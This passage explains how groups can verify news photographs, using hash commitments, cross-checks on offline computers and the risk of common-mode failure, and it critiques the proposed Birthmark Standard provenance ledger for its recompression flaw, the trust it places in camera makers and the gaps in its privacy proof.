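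Members can also show that they didn't copy from one another. Before they compare notes, each member writes down what they saw, adds a long random number and hashes the two together. Without the random number, somebody could guess a short statement and test the guess against the hash. Each member then sends the hash to several parties who have no reason to protect one another, such as two rival newspapers, the company that owns the bridge and its workers' union. Once all the hashes have arrived, the members publish their statements and numbers, and anyone can check them against the hashes.

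Witnesses can each lodge a hash of their statement before hearing the others' accounts, and publish the statements later. If the statements agree on an unexpected detail, nobody can have adjusted their story after hearing the others. Each witness may lodge only one hash, since a person who lodged a thousand versions could publish whichever fitted best. The method doesn't expose people who agreed on a false story beforehand. As with any outside record, the hashes prove only that the statements existed by the time they were lodged.

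### When the checking device lies

An adversary who controls the editor's phone can make it display "verified" for any file without forging a signature, so checking the file again on that phone is pointless.

A group can instead check the file on several computers that have never been online, from different makers and with different operating systems. One member brings the file on a write-once disc. Each computer calculates the hash and checks the signature, and the members read the results aloud. They should also include a few files they have altered themselves, to detect a computer that approves everything. This test would not detect a computer that gives false results only for the bridge photograph.

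Witnesses that share a flaw can all fail together, which is called common-mode failure. If each of three computers independently has a 5% chance of giving a false result for the file, the chance that all three do so is about 0.01%. If they all use the same checking software, and there is a 1% chance that it has a flaw the forger can exploit, the chance that all three give a false result rises to about 1%. The computers therefore need checking software that different people wrote separately. Reading the source code isn't enough, because a compiler, the program that turns source code into something a computer can run, can add a back door that the source doesn't contain, as Ken Thompson explained in a 1984 lecture.

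People can't avoid computers altogether. SHA-256 processes a file in blocks of 64 bytes, with 64 rounds of arithmetic per block. At 15 minutes per round, hashing a 5-megabyte photograph with pencil and paper would take more than 140 years.

Staying offline also makes it harder to check for revocation. This check is optional under C2PA, but it requires querying the issuer over the internet unless the manifest contains an earlier confirmation. The group can use a separate online computer only for this check, and query the issuer from more than one network. The answer could still be false, but that would not affect the hash and signature results. These precautions do not protect the group from a computer that somebody altered before the sale, or from a photograph that exploits a flaw in the validator when opened.

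### The Birthmark Standard

A group of friends can't check pictures for the whole public. Ryan (2026), in *The Birthmark Standard*, proposes a network that journalism organisations, fact-checkers and press-freedom groups would run together. It would work in four steps:

1. The camera hashes the pixels and encrypts a token derived from its sensor's calibration data. It sends both to two servers that different organisations run.
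2. Each server passes the token to the camera's maker but keeps back the hash of the picture. The maker confirms that the token belongs to a genuine sensor and signs an approval.
3. The servers submit the record to a shared ledger. The organisations that run the ledger accept it if both approvals are in order and at least 67% of them agree.
4. Anybody can later hash a picture and look for it in the ledger.

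No single company could remove the record, and it would survive if someone deleted the manifest. At 153 bytes per record, a million pictures a day would add only about 56 gigabytes a year, which a small organisation could afford to store.

However, the design doesn't deliver its main promise. Ryan claims that pictures remain verifiable after social networks recompress them, but the ledger stores an ordinary SHA-256 hash of the pixels, which a recompressed copy no longer matches. The lookup would work for a copy that had lost only its metadata, but it would fail for most of the copies people see online, which are the ones the network is meant for.

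Makers also keep more power than one might expect with a shared ledger. Ryan writes that a forger would have to compromise a maker's approval system and two servers, but the approval system alone seems to be enough. Someone who controlled it could approve an invented camera and send its pictures through two honest servers, and the pictures would pass their checks. Pictures from a genuine camera would also pass if an attacker used it as a signing oracle, making it sign images of the attacker's choice. Ryan acknowledges that the design assumes honest firmware from the maker and does not cover staged scenes.

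On phones, the app would use the sensor's noise pattern as a source of randomness when it creates a key and then discard the pattern, so later signatures wouldn't be tied to the sensor. The key would sit in the phone's ordinary security hardware, where an attacker with root access could probably use it much as Buchanan used the Pixel's key.

Ryan used ProVerif, a program for analysing cryptographic protocols, to prove that makers and outside observers can't connect a camera with its pictures. The proof covers only privacy, and assumes that makers and servers don't cooperate. In the model used for the proof, the server sends the maker only the encrypted token, but in the full design the maker also receives and signs a hash of the record that later appears in the ledger. A maker could therefore hash every public record, find the ones it had approved and match them to sensors.

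A single software flaw could also compromise every organisation running the ledger. Ryan recommends ten organisations and calculates that the system withstands the compromise of three. If each independently has a 10% chance of being compromised, the chance that four or more are compromised is 1.3%. But all ten would run the same software and install the same upgrades. If there is also a 5% chance of a flaw that lets an attacker compromise all ten, the chance that four or more are compromised rises to 6.2%.

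So far the network exists only as a prototype on a Raspberry Pi, a small hobby computer, and Ryan projected the full system's speeds from benchmarks. Organisations could use its most valuable idea, keeping one list of hashes in several hands, without any camera maker taking part. They could accept hashes from anyone, without claiming that a genuine camera took the picture. Ryan wants members with a shared mission, arguing that they are less likely to put profit first. But the list would be better protected against rewriting if the members included a few who were eager to expose cheating by the others.
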